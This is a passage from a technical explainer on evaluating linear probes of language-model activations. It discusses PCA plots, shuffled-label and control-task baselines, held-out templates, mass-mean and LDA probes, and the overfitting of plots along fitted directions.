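| Gemma4-31B | average | 0.846 | 0.867 | 0.872 |
| Qwen3-8B | middle token | 0.807 | 0.861 | 0.873 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | middle token | 0.794 | 0.849 | 0.862 |
| Gemma4-31B | middle token | 0.744 | 0.783 | 0.793 |

For averaged activations, the first eight components provide 93% of the improvement over chance that 128 components provide; for single tokens, the figure is 81% to 83%. The leading components therefore contain most of the information about these labels, which fits the view that high-variance directions often matter.

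A scatter plot shows only two of the eight components. If the eight class means are equally far apart, two components can hold at most 2/7, or 29%, of the between-class variance. Jeong and colleagues do not report a score for two components, so their results do not establish how well a scatter plot would show the eight kinds of step.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, used both plots and full-dimensional probes to study whether fine-tuning a model on a question-answering task makes its wrong answers easier to detect. For three models and three datasets, they trained logistic regressions on the full activations of each layer to predict whether an answer was correct. They used half of the held-out questions to choose the layer and the other half for testing.

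The probes gave mixed results. The table shows the AUROC at the best layer for LLaMA-3.2-3B, before and after fine-tuning with three methods that train only a small number of added parameters:

| Dataset | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.85 to 0.86 |
| NQ-Open | 0.75 | 0.71 to 0.74 |
| SQuAD | 0.71 | 0.72 to 0.78 |

In all three models, the scores rose on TriviaQA and fell on NQ-Open, though some of the changes were tiny. Hu and colleagues also plotted the first two components at the best layers and saw no clearer separation between correct and incorrect answers after fine-tuning. They warn against treating this as evidence that the classes are inseparable, because the plots keep only two directions out of, for example, 3,072. They base their claims about separability on the probes. The same caution applies to the three-component plots by Teo and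 colleagues.

### Random labels and control tasks

Even on held-out data, a score above 50% can be luck. If a probe guesses at random on 100 test points, its accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so 58% is weak evidence of class separation. Choosing the best of several layers makes a lucky score more likely. If a probe guessed independently at each of 32 layers, the best layer would reach about 60% on average.

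Shuffling the labels shows how high a score can get by chance. The researcher assigns the training labels to the inputs at random, trains the probe again and measures its score on the test set with the true labels. After many repetitions, the real score should exceed nearly all of the shuffled ones. Each repetition has to include every choice made for the real result, such as picking the best layer, or the shuffled scores will be too low for a fair comparison.

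Jeong and colleagues shuffled their training labels 1,000 times. They used the same shuffled labels at every layer and averaged the scores over the same layers as in the real test. All 96 comparisons, across different models, labels, activation types and measures, gave a *p*-value below 0.001, so chance is not a plausible explanation for their scores.

Shuffling can't detect a probe that learns something real but irrelevant. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers catalogued many kinds of information that probes could extract from activations between 2016 and 2019. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examined how much of a probe's success reflects the representation and how much the probe's own ability to learn a task.

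For a control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label, but what it memorises also works on new sentences, because the words recur. With ordinary shuffling, nothing carries over to new data. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Popular probes for part-of-speech tagging had low selectivity, so their high accuracy on the real task was hard to interpret.

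The same idea applies to statements about cities. One could give each country a random label and train a probe to predict the label of the country named in a statement. If the probe succeeds on new statements about the same countries, it can identify individual countries and could do the same in the real task wherever a country correlates with truth. Testing on countries absent from the training set rules this out.

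Simple baselines can reveal how much a probe might owe to properties other than the label. Jeong and colleagues trained one classifier on the words of each passage and another on its position in the reasoning:

| Model | Position only | Words only | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.708 | 0.854 | 0.895 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

The activations contain more information about the labels than the words do, but the words alone account for much of the score. For Qwen2.5-7B, the two scores differ by only 0.041. Reporting a plot or probe score for the activations without this comparison would overstate the finding.

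They also used the same method on passages from a Harry Potter novel, labeled by five functions, such as questions and assertions. The AUROC averaged over all layers was 0.551, compared with 0.936 for reasoning steps with equally small samples. A method that produced high scores for any labels would have scored higher on the novel. However, the two kinds of text differ in many ways, so the gap doesn't precisely measure anything about reasoning.

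### New templates and topics

A random split puts the same templates and topics in both the training and test sets. A probe that detects question marks instead of harmful requests would pass every test described so far, except perhaps the comparison with a words-only baseline. Testing on a whole template, topic or dataset that was left out of training can catch such a probe.

Jeong and colleagues tested their Qwen3-8B probes on two benchmarks they had not used for training. The probes reached an average AUROC of 0.938 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.948 on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. On GPQA-Diamond, the AUROCs for individual labels ranged from 0.902 for deductions to 0.983 for passages that extract information from the question.

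They also selected test passages containing words typical of a different label, such as an arithmetic passage with vocabulary associated with recalling a formula. The Qwen3-8B probes still reached 0.919 on these passages. This test is harder than a random split because a probe that relied mainly on such words would fail.

Splitting data by reasoning trace can still leave overlap between the training and test sets. The researchers kept all passages from a trace in the same set, but models had sometimes answered the same question more than once. For Qwen3-8B, 14 of 608 questions ended up in both sets. This overlap is too small to explain the scores, and the new benchmarks avoid it.

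A probe's accuracy may drop on a new dataset because the probe learned a confound, because the model represents the label differently for the new inputs, or because the best threshold is different. AUROC helps identify the last case. If accuracy falls to 50% on the new data but AUROC stays high, the probe's direction still separates the classes and only the threshold is wrong.

### Mass-mean probes

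Marks and Tegmark call the difference-of-means probe, which scores an activation *x* by δ·*x*, a mass-mean probe. It has no training procedure beyond computing two averages, so it can't rotate its direction to fit individual points. For new inputs that resemble the training data, they also define a version that corrects for the within-class covariance *W*:

δ′*W*⁻¹*x*.

This is the score along the Fisher discriminant.

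Whether to use the difference of class means or the best linear classifier depends on whether the goal is to find the direction that represents a property or to classify examples accurately. Suppose a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated property along another that isn't perpendicular to it. The best classifier tilts away from the unrelated property to reduce its influence, so it no longer points along the truth direction. The difference of means averages out the unrelated property if it is equally common in both classes. Marks and Tegmark found that mass-mean probes, which use the difference of means, generalised about as well as other probes and that their directions affected the model's answers more strongly.

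The corrected version usually classifies similar inputs better, provided the researcher has enough data to estimate *W*. Jeong and colleagues first reduce the activations to 128 principal components and then apply linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which extends the Fisher discriminant to several classes. For averaged activations, one can compare their results over the same layers:

| Model | Difference of means | With LDA |
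|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The correction helps all three models, and it helps Gemma4-31B the most. But the plain difference of means already performs far above chance, so the separation does not depend on the correction. Reducing to 128 components before applying LDA probably loses little here, since going from 32 to 128 components added at most 0.013.

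*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compares methods for detecting concepts in a language model's activations. The difference of means was among the best methods, while PCA did worse than most. The benchmark uses a principal component as a detector, which is a stricter test than looking for clusters in a plot, but the result is consistent with the earlier algebra.

### Plots along a fitted direction

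A researcher can plot activations along the direction of a probe instead of the first two principal components. This avoids the main weakness of PCA plots because the axis is chosen using the labels. But for the same reason, the plot can show separation even when the labels are random, if it uses the points the probe was fit on.

The effect is large even if we use only the difference between the class means. Suppose two classes of *m* points each come from the same round cloud in *d* dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Their sample means will be about √(2*d*/*m*) apart by chance. In 4,096 dimensions, this is about 9 standard deviations for 100 points per class and 4 for 500. If we project the same points onto the line through their means, they form two clearly separated groups, even though the labels are random and new points from the two classes would overlap completely.

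Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, which weakens the effect. An effective number of dimensions then replaces *d* in the formula. It is the square of the sum of the within-class variances, divided by the sum of their squares. It is about 22 for the earlier 100-dimension example, and two random classes of 500 points would be only 0.3 standard deviations apart along their difference of means.

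Probes that fit the data more closely have the same problem. By Cover's theorem, a hyperplane can separate any two-class labelling of 1,000 points in general position in 4,096 dimensions. Some direction even gives all fitted points in one class the same score and all those in the other class a different score, so the Fisher ratio has no upper limit. A histogram of the fitted points along such a direction shows two narrow peaks whatever the labels are.

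In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied why steering vectors work for some behaviours and not for others. Researchers add a steering vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Braun used the difference between the mean activations for answers that show a behaviour and answers that don't. For 36 behaviours, Braun compared this direction with two other fitted directions, one from LDA and one from logistic regression, by projecting 500 activations of each kind from Llama 2-7B-Chat onto all three.

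In Braun's thesis, the two kinds of activations were clearly separate along the difference of means for behaviours that were easy to steer, and overlapped for those that were hard to steer. Along the LDA direction, even the hard-to-steer example showed no overlap. Braun notes that LDA finds directions with less overlap by design. But the plots show the same activations used to fit the directions, and there are only 1,000 of them in 4,096 dimensions. LDA could separate randomly labelled activations just as well, so the lack of overlap is not evidence that the model represents the behaviour linearly.

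The results for the difference of means have better support. Across the 36 behaviours, steering tended to be more successful when the classes were farther apart along this line, relative to their spread. Braun measured steering success on separate prompts, so overfitting alone would not produce this relation.

Distances along the difference of means did not correlate significantly with distances along the LDA direction. Braun attributes this to the shape of the activation clusters, which LDA takes into account. Overfitting could also explain it, because when LDA can separate almost any two groups of points, distances along its direction depend partly on noise. Measuring the distances on held-out activations would help distinguish these explanations.

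Jeong and colleagues fit a direction for one kind of reasoning step on the training passages, then plot the test passages with that direction as the horizontal axis. The vertical axis is the first principal component of what remains after removing that direction. If the labels were random, the colours would overlap along the horizontal axis, however many dimensions the activations had.
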